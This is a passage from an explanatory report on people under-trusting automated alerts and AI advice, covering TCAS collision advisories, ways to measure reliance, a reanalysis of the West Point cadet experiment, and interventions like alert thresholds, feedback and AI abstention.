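The 757's crew followed their TCAS advisory at once. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when they heard "climb", and they kept descending, so both aircraft were descending at the same time. According to Learmount, an aviation journalist, the controller's repeated instruction may have confirmed the Tupolev crew's decision. The repetition should have had little extra influence, since the controller did not know what advisory either crew had received. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports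 that the Tupolev's crew never told the controller about their advisory.

The crew received incompatible instructions from the controller and the automated system for avoiding the same collision, and they kept to the controller's because they had already started following it. They did not reject the system's warning that another aircraft was dangerously close, since the controller's instruction was also meant to avoid that aircraft. Their choice could show that they trusted a person more than a machine, but the order of the instructions could also explain it, because the controller spoke first.

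The clarity of the rules also matters. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' view that TCAS "provides only one procedure" after an advisory, which is to follow it, and that crews need unambiguous instructions for this to work. EUROCONTROL's George Paulson responded to the findings by calling for commonly enforced European rules on collision avoidance systems. A crew unsure which command took priority could have obeyed the controller even if they fully trusted TCAS.

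The TCAS software of the time also did not reverse its instructions when one crew ignored their advisory and the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically as they climbed or descended. The current version can reverse the complying crew's instructions if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest approach.

A similar conflict arose over Switzerland in June 2011, between an Airbus A319 and a small Hahn Air jet. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that both of the jet's pilots were experienced managers at the airline. They began to climb as TCAS instructed, but nine seconds later a controller told them to descend, and they did. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart with a vertical gap of only 50 feet. Unlike the Tupolev's crew, these pilots had started to follow the advisory before abandoning it, so commitment to an earlier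 plan can't explain their choice. The investigation found no explanation for it.

### Which causes count as under-trust

In the 2016 survey, 131 pilots gave a reason for not following an advisory. Seventy-seven of the answers fit one of five causes:

| Cause | Pilots | Under-trust? |
|---|---|---|
| **Other aircraft in sight** | 59 | Probably, in many cases |
| **Distrust of TCAS** | 6 | Yes, unless the advisory was false |
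| **Conflicting instruction from a controller** | 5 | Possibly |
| **Slow or faulty handling** | 5 | No |
| **Missed or misread display** | 2 | No |

Of the other 54 pilots, 20 said that the advisory had ended before they could respond, and 14 said that they were close to the ground. EUROCONTROL judged that about 38% of all the reasons might be legitimate. If so, pilots failed to follow about 7% of advisories without a good reason.

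Pilots who can see the other aircraft have their own evidence, but it is often less reliable than they think. They may misjudge the aircraft's height or be looking at the wrong one. In one case that EUROCONTROL describes, the crew of an RJ100 airliner on approach saw an ultralight that they believed was above them. They received a TCAS advisory to climb, but descended to pass beneath the ultralight. It was actually 200 feet below them, and the two aircraft passed within about 130 metres of each other horizontally.

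These pilots may overrate their own reading of the situation, as many of the radiologists who underweighted AI predictions did, without having a low opinion of TCAS. This can reasonably be called under-trust if the term means giving the advisory too little weight in the decision. But pilots' sightings of the other aircraft cannot explain all the failures to follow advisories in the radar data. Above 29,000 feet, where the other aircraft is usually harder to spot in time, crews followed only 16% of instructions to climb or descend by the strict test.

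Open distrust was rare, and EUROCONTROL listed those six answers among the potentially legitimate ones because the advisories may have been false. The crew of a Boeing 777 gave a clearer example of under-trust. They were descending to 4,000 feet while a small jet climbed towards them, and they received a TCAS advisory to keep descending through the jet's altitude, then another to descend faster. They levelled off instead, because the captain feared that descending would bring them closer to the jet. The two aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart, with 100 to 200 feet between them vertically. EUROCONTROL blames a lack of training. The captain's fear is easy to understand, since the display does not show why descending towards another aircraft would be safe.

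Some pilots fail to follow an advisory because they misunderstand it rather than distrust it. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly, and many pilots who were trying to comply climbed or descended faster instead. The current version uses "Level off, level off".

Slow reactions are harder to classify because deliberate and unintentional delays look the same on radar. Many aviation experts believe that pilots often delay their response to a level-off advisory until they reach the altitude the controller assigned. A pilot who does this on purpose is discounting the advisory, perhaps because the aircraft would have levelled off anyway.

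The weak responses, which make up more than a quarter of the responses recorded on radar, raise the same difficulty. A pilot might climb too gently because they doubt the advisory, worry about passengers standing in the cabin, or lack practice. An airline crew receives an advisory about once in 6,600 flight hours, so many crews have responded to one only in a simulator. A weak climb still gains some height, whereas an operator who only partly believes a leak alarm may leave the pumps running.

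## How under-trust is measured

Pilots flew either 55% or 89% of collision advisories correctly, depending on how researchers counted. The choice of measure also varies in research on other kinds of machine advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice and found little agreement on what to count. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice. None of these measures shows how often people rejected correct advice.

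### Weight of advice

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an operator thinks a pipeline is leaking at kilometre 40, the software puts the leak at kilometre 60, and the operator sends the repair crew to kilometre 46. The operator's estimate has moved 6 of the 20 kilometres towards the software's, so the weight of advice is 0.3.

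Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate the operator and the software are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to err in one direction, the ideal weight on the software's advice is the operator's average squared error divided by the sum of both. With typical errors of 10 kilometres for the operator and 5 for the software, the ideal weight is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, so the operator has moved much too little. If the software's typical error is 15 kilometres, the ideal weight is 0.31, so the operator has moved almost exactly the right amount.

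An average weight can also mislead, because 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way to the advice, or that three in ten people adopted it completely and the others ignored it. The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. Its main limitation here is that it needs numerical advice, and most detectors send an alert instead.

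### Answers before and after the advice

For yes-or-no questions, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, recommend asking for an answer, showing the advice, and letting the person answer again. They leave out rounds in which the advice agrees with the first answer. Someone who keeps an answer that the AI has just confirmed may be relying on the AI or on themselves, and nobody can tell which. The remaining rounds give two rates:

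relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / rounds with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / rounds with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a person answers 100 questions with this result:

| | Advice correct | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer correct** | 56 | 14 |
| **First answer wrong** | 24 | 6 |

The person switches to the advice in 6 of the 24 rounds where correct advice contradicts a wrong answer, so relative AI reliance is 25%. In the 14 rounds where wrong advice contradicts a correct answer, the person keeps that answer 12 times, so relative self-reliance is 86%. If the person also keeps every answer that the advice confirms, 74 final answers are correct. Following the advice every time would have given 80, so this person under-trusts it. The final answer still matches the advice in 62 of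 the 80 rounds with correct advice, or 78%, mostly because the person already had the right answer.

Neither rate means much without the other. Someone who switches at every disagreement scores 100% for relative AI reliance and 0% for relative self-reliance. The two rates add up to about 100% for anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, however often they switch. The rates for the person in the example add up to 111%, only slightly better than 100%.

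In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed important features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Reporting only the increase would have made these explanations look better than they were.

This method needs a lot of data. Only 38 of the 100 rounds above count towards either rate, and fewer than ten would if the person and the AI were each right 95% of the time. It also requires people to give a first answer, which they may then feel committed to defending. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for one. A control room operator often has no first answer, because the alert arrives before they have looked at anything.

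### Responses to correct and false alerts

When there is no first answer, researchers can count how often people act on correct alerts and how often they act on false ones. An operator who acts on 70% of both is not telling them apart. One who acts on 70% of correct alerts and 10% of false ones is using other evidence well, but may be too cautious.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations had a similar effect on adherence whether the advice was right or wrong, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at recognising correct advice.

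Wiczorek and colleagues turned the two rates into a single measure of compliance by comparing them with how the same person performs without cues. They calculated a cutoff, *c*, for how strong the evidence must seem before the person reports an event:

*c* = −½ × (*z* of the hit rate + *z* of the false alarm rate)

compliance = *c* without cues − *c* when the cue signals an event

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose an operator working alone catches 80% of events and wrongly reports 20% of non-events, which gives a cutoff of 0. When the detector alerts, the operator acts on 94% of correct alerts and 44% of false ones. The cutoff is then −0.70, so compliance is 0.70. A compliance of zero would mean the alert had no effect.

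An operator who acts on 94% of correct alerts can still under-trust them. If 90% of alerts are correct, both kinds of error are equally serious, and events are as common as non-events overall, the ideal shift for this operator is about 1.31. An ideal operator with the same eyesight would act on about 98% of correct alerts and 68% of false ones. The operator in the example gives the alert little more than half its proper weight, and the clearest sign is that they reject too many *false* alerts.

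These rates also don't always show how a person reaches a decision. Schuler and Yang measured what they call blind compliance, counting only the alerts that people acted on without looking at the photographs. This measure is zero for someone who ignores every alert, and also for someone who checks every alert and acts on exactly the correct ones. To tell these two people apart, an experimenter has to record both whether they checked and whether they acted.

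### Performance against the ideal

Another approach is to measure how much of the possible benefit people get from a detector:

share of possible gain = (aided score − unaided score) / (ideal score − unaided score)

In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, participants with the more accurate cues reached a d′ of 2.39 in their last block. They had scored 1.18 without cues just before, and would have scored 3.03 by following the cues alone. They therefore gained 1.21 of the 1.85 they could have gained by following the cues, or 65%. Their share of the best possible gain was probably lower, because an ideal participant would have combined the cue with the image and done better than the cue alone.

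The result depends heavily on which unaided score is used as the baseline. Participants given the less accurate cues scored 1.46 with them in the last block, and would have scored 1.93 by following the cues alone. Measured from their first unaided block, when they scored 0.98, they obtained about half the possible gain. Measured from the later unaided block, when practice had raised their score to 1.41, they obtained about a tenth.

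A shortfall also has more than one possible cause. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by misjudging which advice to follow. Suppose 50 of 100 alerts are correct. An ideal operator, using everything on the screen, accepts 60 alerts and makes 86 right decisions. A real operator accepts only 30 and makes 60 right decisions. If that operator had accepted the 30 most convincing alerts, 29 would have been correct, and 78 decisions would have been right. Of the 26 right decisions lost, 8 are therefore due to accepting too few alerts and 18 to accepting the wrong ones.

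Of the 26 decisions lost, 8 come from accepting too few alerts and 18 from accepting the wrong ones. This operator under-trusts the detector, but misreading the evidence causes most of the losses, and a campaign to raise trust would not fix that.

An ideal score is also hard to calculate outside the laboratory, because researchers need to know how accurate the detector and the person are, and how much their errors overlap.

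### Trust questionnaires

Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review also asked people for ratings, such as how much they trusted the AI or how confident they felt. Ratings are easy to collect, but they predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for 18% of the variation in how often people followed it.

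Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, surveyed people's attitudes to AI and automation, then a week later asked 2,784 of them to check AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic factors. The sceptics did best, because they noticed more of the AI's errors. Treating low scores on the attitude survey as a sign of under-trust would therefore have misclassified the most accurate checkers.

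Under-trust is better measured by asking operators how many of the next 100 alerts they expect to be correct than by asking about their general attitudes, which have no correct value. If an operator answers 30 and the record shows 50, the operator underestimates the detector by 20 percentage points. However, this estimate does not determine how the operator will act. In betting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants overestimated the statistical model and still bet against it.

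### Response times

Researchers should measure an operator's hesitation from the alert, not the event. If an alarm sounds 35 seconds after a pipe breaks and the crew responds 40 seconds after the break, the crew took only five seconds to respond to the alarm.

The most common mistake is leaving out unanswered alerts. Suppose operators receive ten correct alerts. They respond to six in 10 seconds, to one in 50 seconds, and never to the other three. The recorded times average 16 seconds, and 86% of those responses meet a 30-second deadline. Counting all ten alerts, only 60% get a response in time. The average response time would fall if operators started rejecting the alerts they now answer slowly.

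Some experimenters combine speed and accuracy in one score, so people who perform differently can score the same. Schuler and Yang gave participants five points for finding a threat, minus half a point for each second they took, and nothing if they missed it. Someone who finds every threat in eight seconds averages one point per threat, the same as someone who finds a quarter of them in two seconds each and misses the rest.

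Researchers cannot tell from response time alone why an operator was slow, as with the pilots' slow reactions on radar. A quick response is also ambiguous because the operator may already have noticed the event, as air traffic controllers often had before a conflict alert sounded.

### The West Point experiment

The aircraft-identification experiment with West Point cadets shows how much a measure of under-trust can depend on its denominator. It repeated a task from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants compared an aircraft's features, such as the shape of its wings and tail, with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

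Participants practised five times with feedback and then completed ten test rounds, in which parts of the aircraft were obscured and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was correct.

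Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people changed their answers. After AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as aversion among people with the least background, automation bias among those with some, and better-judged reliance among those with the most. But their measure doesn't distinguish switches to the right answer from switches to the wrong one, so a rate of 25% could reflect better use of advice than a rate of 16%.

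An appendix to the study does separate them. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. That is evidence of better switching, but this share leaves out everyone who kept a wrong answer, so it cannot measure under-trust.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analyzed errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the answer. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4% of the time and followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% and 9.0% for the public.

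These percentages are shares of 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, the two groups should have had about 524 and 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The published totals therefore seem to include all such rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong. The design made about half of the advice correct, so the counts can be set against a better estimate of how often each error was possible:

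| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier rounds with AI advice** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Counted as following wrong advice** | 20 | 143 |
| **Share of all these rounds** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| **Share of rounds with wrong advice (estimate)** | 8% | 18% |
| **Counted as rejecting correct advice** | 229 | 718 |
| **Share of all these rounds** | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| **Share of rounds with correct advice (estimate)** | 89% | 90% |

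The estimates for wrong advice closely match those from a separate analysis in the paper. Using only rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues predicted that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The figures for correct advice cannot be rejection rates. All 229 rounds could be genuine rejections only if the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 229 of about 258 rounds, but the cadets had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly. Even if they had guessed, they would have been wrong in only about 129 rounds, and the AI would have confirmed a correct first answer in the rest.

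According to the paper, the analysis covered only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that. Advice that is right half the time contradicts about half of all first answers, so the totals should have been nearer 260 and 780. The error probably arose because Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to match the recommendation. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed had not switched, and so was apparently counted as having rejected correct advice.

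Under-trust should be measured as a share of the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. The paper's supplement does not report these rounds separately, so their number can only be roughly estimated. If the cadets were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, there were about 59 such rounds. Cadets switched in about 29 of them (258 minus 229), so they rejected the correct advice about half the time.

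The public got 52% of the practice rounds right. The same calculation gives about 382 rounds, 78 switches and a rejection rate of about 80%. These estimates are fragile because the test rounds were harder than the practice rounds. If just ten fewer cadet rounds had contained correct advice, the cadets' rate would be about two-thirds. Still, the estimates show that the cadets could have accepted correct advice much more readily than the public, even though the published figures of 44.4% and 45.1% are similar.

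Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but this comparison uses the same counts and needs to be recalculated. The finding that cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice is much more reliable. The difference may even be larger than reported, because the cadets probably had more correct answers that wrong advice could change.

Even a properly calculated rejection rate would not establish under-trust in this experiment, because the AI's advice was right only half the time on a two-way question, no better than a coin toss. When such advice contradicts someone who is right 77% of the time, the person is right in 77% of those disagreements and should keep the first answer. The participants did not know this, because the experimenters described the AI's testing but not its accuracy. Some may have trusted the AI less than that description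 warranted, but no one could have trusted it too little given its measured accuracy.

The experiment is a good test of algorithm aversion in the strict sense because it randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. Young, university-educated members of the public switched in 12.1% and 11.1%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment showed no sign of bias against the AI. The paper's descriptive tables give overall switching rates about twice as high without explaining the discrepancy, so the comparison between advisers is more useful than the exact rates.

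The results also illustrate how weakly general trust predicts behaviour. Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on an index of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59) but changed their answers only about half as often. They did change their answers more often when told that the adviser had completed its testing (8.5% of rounds) than when told it had not (4.6%).

The groups also differed in other ways, which makes it hard to attribute the cadets' results to their training. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

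A larger military study, *Black Box Warfare*, did report aversion (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system and found them averse to the system's recommendations, especially when a strike might cause high collateral damage. Greater caution in those cases is partly reasonable, because a more harmful mistake calls for stronger evidence. But according to a reader's comment below the abstract, the experiments also found a preference for human analysts over the AI, which caution about the strike would not explain.

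### When nobody learns whether a rejected alert was right

Experimenters know which advice was correct because they created it, but hospitals and control rooms often learn whether an alert was correct only if staff acted on it. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, for example, the panel did not recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged, and nobody yet knows how many of them had cancer. If an organisation assumes that every rejected alert was false, its staff will appear never to reject a correct one.

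The record of accepted alerts can be misleading too. When staff act on a correct alert, they may prevent the event it warned of. Someone who later sees that the patient never developed sepsis, or that the network suffered no damage, may classify the alert as false.

Alert logs usually record what a person clicked but not why. An operator may click "dismiss" because the alert looks false, because a colleague is already dealing with it, or because the window covers something important. Effort also affects the choice. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions when they had to enter a correction for each error they flagged. Acceptance may also rise, with no change in trust, when a hospital requires a written reason for every dismissal but none for an acceptance.

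Many organisations therefore fall back on the override rate, the share of alerts that staff reject. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) warns against confusing how much people rely on advice with how good their decisions are. Suppose 70 of 100 alerts are correct and staff reject 30, giving an override rate of 30%. Every decision is right if they reject the 30 false alerts, but only 40 are right if they reject 30 correct ones.

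### Audits, follow-up and test alerts

An organisation can estimate the missing outcomes by investigating a random sample of rejected alerts. Suppose staff accept 400 of 1,000 alerts and reject the other 600, and 120 of the accepted alerts prove correct. Auditors examine 100 of the rejected alerts and find that 6 were correct. That suggests about 36 of the 600 were correct, so staff acted on 120 of about 156 correct alerts, or about 77%. The estimated PPV is then about 16%, compared with 12% if all the rejected alerts were assumed to be false.

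The sample has to be random, because auditors who look only at rejections that led to complaints will overestimate how often rejections are mistaken. It also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If 6 alerts in a sample of 100 are correct, the full 600 could contain anywhere from about 13 to 76 correct alerts, which puts the share of correct alerts acted on between 61% and 90%. Where deciding if an alert was correct requires judgement, as in sepsis, the auditors should not know whether staff accepted it, because knowing could sway them.

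Some outcomes take time to emerge, so follow-up in cancer screening can last years. The London study, for example, traced women for 39 months. Investigators miss cancers that were present when the panel rejected the flag if follow-up is too short, but if it is too long, they may count cancers that developed afterwards and mistake a sound rejection for an error.

Seeded test alerts let an organisation measure under-trust without waiting for a real event. The organisation inserts a simulated event into the normal stream of work and records what the operator does. Airport security services, for example, add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The organisation knows the right response in advance and can time the operator's response exactly. It should also include some false alerts, because otherwise an operator who acted on every alert would get a perfect score.

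Test alerts can alter the behaviour they are meant to measure. In the earlier example, with 99 correct alerts among 1,098, adding 100 correct test alerts would raise the PPV from 9% to about 17%. Operators who noticed the change would have good reason to respond more often. Operators may also learn to recognise the tests. Keeping tests rare and realistic reduces both problems, but rare tests produce few results. If operators act on 14 of 20 test alerts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so a single operator's score over a few weeks is weak evidence.

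Tests of under-trust need safeguards. In a control room, a supervisor must be able to stop a test before anyone shuts down a pipeline, and a test must never delay the response to a real event.

### Telling under-trust from a poor detector

An organisation needs six kinds of figures to tell whether the problem lies with its operators or its detector:

- the number of cases examined and real events, including events the detector missed
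- the number of alerts and the share that were correct, based partly on an audit of rejected ones
- the share of correct alerts that operators acted on
- the share of false alerts that operators acted on
- the share of correct alerts that led to action before the deadline
- how bad a missed event is compared with a needless response

The two control rooms below each reject 70% of their alerts. In both, a missed event is ten times as bad as a needless response.

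| | Control room A | Control room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases examined** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Real events that triggered an alert** | 10 of 12 | 60 of 72 |
| **Alerts** | 100 | 100 |
| **PPV** | 10% | 60% |
| **Correct alerts acted on** | 9 of 10 | 21 of 60 |
| **False alerts acted on** | 21 of 90 | 9 of 40 |
| **Correct alerts acted on in time** | 8 of 10 | 15 of 60 |
| **Loss from operators' decisions** | 31 | 399 |
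| **Loss from acting on every alert** | 90 | 40 |

Losses are measured in units of one needless response and exclude delays and events the detector missed. The operators in room A do well with a detector whose alerts are mostly false. A better detector would help them, but pressure to accept more alerts would probably make their results worse. The operators in room B reject nearly two-thirds of the correct alerts, and acting on every alert would cut their loss by about 90%.

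Room B's figures show that its operators use the alerts badly, but distrust is only one possible reason. Managers could compare quiet shifts with busy ones and ask the operators how many alerts in 100 they expect to be correct. If the operators say 20 when the true figure is 60, they under-trust the detector. If they say 60 and still reject most alerts, managers should look at the workload, the time it takes to respond, and what happens to someone who shuts down the line over a false alert.

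## What reduces under-trust

Researchers have tried many ways to make people more willing to use algorithms, from explaining how the software works to letting users change its answers. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 such experiments. On average, the interventions reduced algorithm aversion by 0.23 standard deviations, which means about 59% of people who received an intervention would be less averse than the average person who did not. Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm had a larger effect (0.55 standard deviations, or about 71%) than interventions aimed at the algorithm or its users.

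Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and of describing the task in more objective terms. Neither approach would help an operator tell a correct alert from a false one. An operator who hears that colleagues find the detector useful has a reason to accept all its alerts more readily, including the false ones.

### Fewer rejections but worse decisions

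Suppose a detector raises 200 alerts, of which 60 are correct, and missing a real event is five times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Managers could run a campaign urging operators to trust the detector, or install a display that makes false alarms easier to recognise.

| | Before | After the campaign | After the new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct alerts rejected** | 24 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
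| **False alerts acted on** | 14 of 140 | 84 of 140 | 14 of 140 |
| **Right decisions** | 162 of 200 | 104 of 200 | 174 of 200 |
| **Loss** | 134 | 144 | 74 |

The display and the campaign each halve the number of correct alerts that operators reject. But the campaign also leads operators to act on 70 more false alerts, which raises the total loss. The campaign would be worthwhile only if a missed event were more than about six times as bad as a needless response. A manager who counted only the rejected correct alerts would think the campaign had worked as well as the display.

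### Setting the alert threshold

If operators ignore alerts because most are false, engineers can raise the threshold. The best setting depends on the base rate *b*, the loss *M* from a missed event and the loss *F* from a needless response. If operators act on every alert, the detector should send one when the likelihood ratio of its evidence is greater than:

(*F*/*M*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*

If one case in 1,000 is a real event and a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless response, the evidence should be at least twice as likely in a real event as in a non-event to justify a response. At a site where one case in 100 is real, a ratio of 0.2 would be enough. A threshold that suits one site can therefore be wrong for another, even if the detector and the relative harm of each error are the same.

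Following the formula can be a mistake if operators do not act on every alert. The next table uses the earlier detector, with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, applied to 100,000 cases that include 100 real events. It compares operators who act on every alert with operators who match, which means acting on a random share of alerts equal to the share that are correct. Again, a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless response.

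| False alarm rate | Loss if operators act on every alert | Real events acted on if they match | Loss if they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1,500 | 9 of 100 | 45,600 |
| **0.1%** | 3,100 | 46 of 100 | 27,000 |
| **0.01%** | 9,000 | 73 of 100 | 13,500 |

Of the three thresholds, the lowest is the best for operators who act on every alert and the worst for operators who match. An engineer who considers the costs but not how staff respond could easily choose the wrong threshold.

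Raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more real events. If operators can check alerts quickly, a low threshold may still be better, because checking almost removed the cry-wolf effect in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment.

### Alerts with more than two levels

A detector can also keep a low threshold and show how likely each event is, for example with a red signal for probable events and an amber one for possible events. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested these likelihood alarms in 1988. According to Wickens and Colcombe, when people were also doing a difficult tracking task, the alarms improved performance on the task they were designed for and did not affect the tracking. In a 2002 study by St. John and Manes, showing likelihoods made people more accurate in a visual search with no second task.

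Wickens and Colcombe had each student pilot use both an ordinary conflict alert and one with a middle level for uncertain cases. Overall, the pilots detected conflicts no faster and no more accurately with the extra level. In the first experiment, their tracking error was about 7% higher with it, and they responded faster when tracking was easy but slower when it was hard. In the second experiment, they were less accurate with the extra level when tracking was hard. Sorkin and colleagues, by contrast, had found a benefit under heavy workload.

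The way the middle level worked may explain the poor result. In the first experiment, 30 of the 37 aircraft that triggered the top level were on conflicting courses, compared with 10 of the 21 that triggered the middle level. Since more than half of all aircraft were on conflicting courses, a middle-level alert gave the pilot almost no information. The middle level also covered the hardest cases, in which the other aircraft would pass at either three miles (a conflict) or four (not a conflict).

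An extra alert level should be more useful when it calls for a different action. Suppose a pipeline operator knows that amber alerts are right 5% of the time and red alerts 60%. The operator could check the pressure after an amber alert and stop the pumps at once after a red one. With only one kind of alert, the operator would have to treat both cases the same way.

### Telling people where an AI is weak

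*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of describing an AI's reliability. In the experiment, 272 people used details such as age, job and education to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 40 judgements and learned after each one whether it was right. A control group worked alone, and four other groups saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

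One of those groups saw only the predictions. Another also saw the AI's overall accuracy, and a third saw its confidence in each prediction. For the fourth, the researchers trained a second model to find the kinds of people the AI tended to make wrong predictions about. This group saw the AI's accuracy for people similar to the one in question, such as 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy.

People working without the AI were right 78% of the time. Those who saw only its predictions were right 79% of the time, and those who also knew its overall accuracy were right 79.6% of the time. Both groups would have done slightly better by always following the AI. People who saw the AI's confidence were right 82.5% of the time, and those who saw its accuracy on similar cases were right 81.5% of the time.

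The next table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed a prediction, compared with showing the prediction alone. The last two columns split the wrong predictions into those where the AI's confidence was suitably low and those where it was misleadingly high.

| Information shown | AI correct | AI wrong, low confidence | AI wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
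| **Overall accuracy** | × 1.3 | × 1.4 | × 1.3 |
| **Confidence in each prediction** | × 2.1 | × 0.6 | × 2.8 |
| **Accuracy on similar cases** | × 2.2 | × 0.6 | × 1.9 |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy seems to have made them more likely to follow its predictions, by about the same factor for correct and wrong ones, although the increases for wrong ones could be due to chance. Details about individual cases helped people choose which predictions to follow, but also made them more likely to believe the AI's confident errors.

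Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the AI's eight errors came with misleadingly high confidence. In practice, that share will depend on the detector. If nearly all of a detector's errors come with high confidence, showing its confidence could do more harm than good, so an organisation should first check the stated confidence against the detector's record.

### Feedback and practice

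Operators who overrate themselves need to see their own mistakes, including the correct alerts they rejected. In control room B, described earlier, an audit could show operators the 39 real events they dismissed, which they might otherwise never hear about.

Feedback on individual cases may not be enough. Bartlett and McCarley's participants received it after every trial and still underweighted the aid. They were right about 85% of the time on their own, compared with 93% for the aid, a difference that is hard to notice one trial at a time. If their errors were independent of the aid's, they would have disagreed with it in about 20 of every 100 trials, and the aid would have been right in about 14 of those. A running tally of disagreements would make the difference easier to see.

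Seeing a detector make real errors during practice corrects the belief that it is perfect, but can also make people less willing to use it. In the 2015 betting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people became less willing even when they also saw their own errors.

According to *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people trusted an algorithm more and used it more often after seeing evidence that it learned from mistakes. Such evidence would justify more trust in a detector only if the detector's accuracy had improved.

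None of this helps an operator who believes the alert but fears punishment for a needless shutdown. In that case, managers would have to change the penalties.

### Showing how the model works

If people distrust an algorithm because they cannot see how it reaches its answers, showing them should help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 280 people who predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. The study's model added up separate effects for factors such as temperature, humidity and time of day. Half the participants saw a graph of each effect before they started.

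Among the 180 participants who chose between the model and their own predictions, 63.9% of those who had seen the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not. The difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few participants, the true effect could range from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 18. Across all 280 participants, average errors were slightly smaller with the graphs (109 bicycles against 116), but this difference could also be due to chance.

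The graphs described the model in general and appeared only once, at the start. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that some participants may have paid little attention to them or found them hard to apply to a particular hour. A control room operator has a similar problem if training covers how the leak software works but the alarm does not show the readings that set it off. Showing those readings would give the operator something to check.

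Explanations can also make people trust a system more than they should, as Dzindolet and colleagues found with the camouflaged-soldier task.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Some designers let an AI withhold its advice (abstain) when it is unsure. This could reduce under-trust by removing the outputs most likely to be wrong, or simply by giving people less advice to evaluate. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested the second possibility in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026).

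In one experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered each question, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and on two of the middle questions they saw "No advice available". The researchers picked those two questions at random, so the experiment did not test an AI that withholds advice when its confidence is low. They measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two questions, where both groups received advice.

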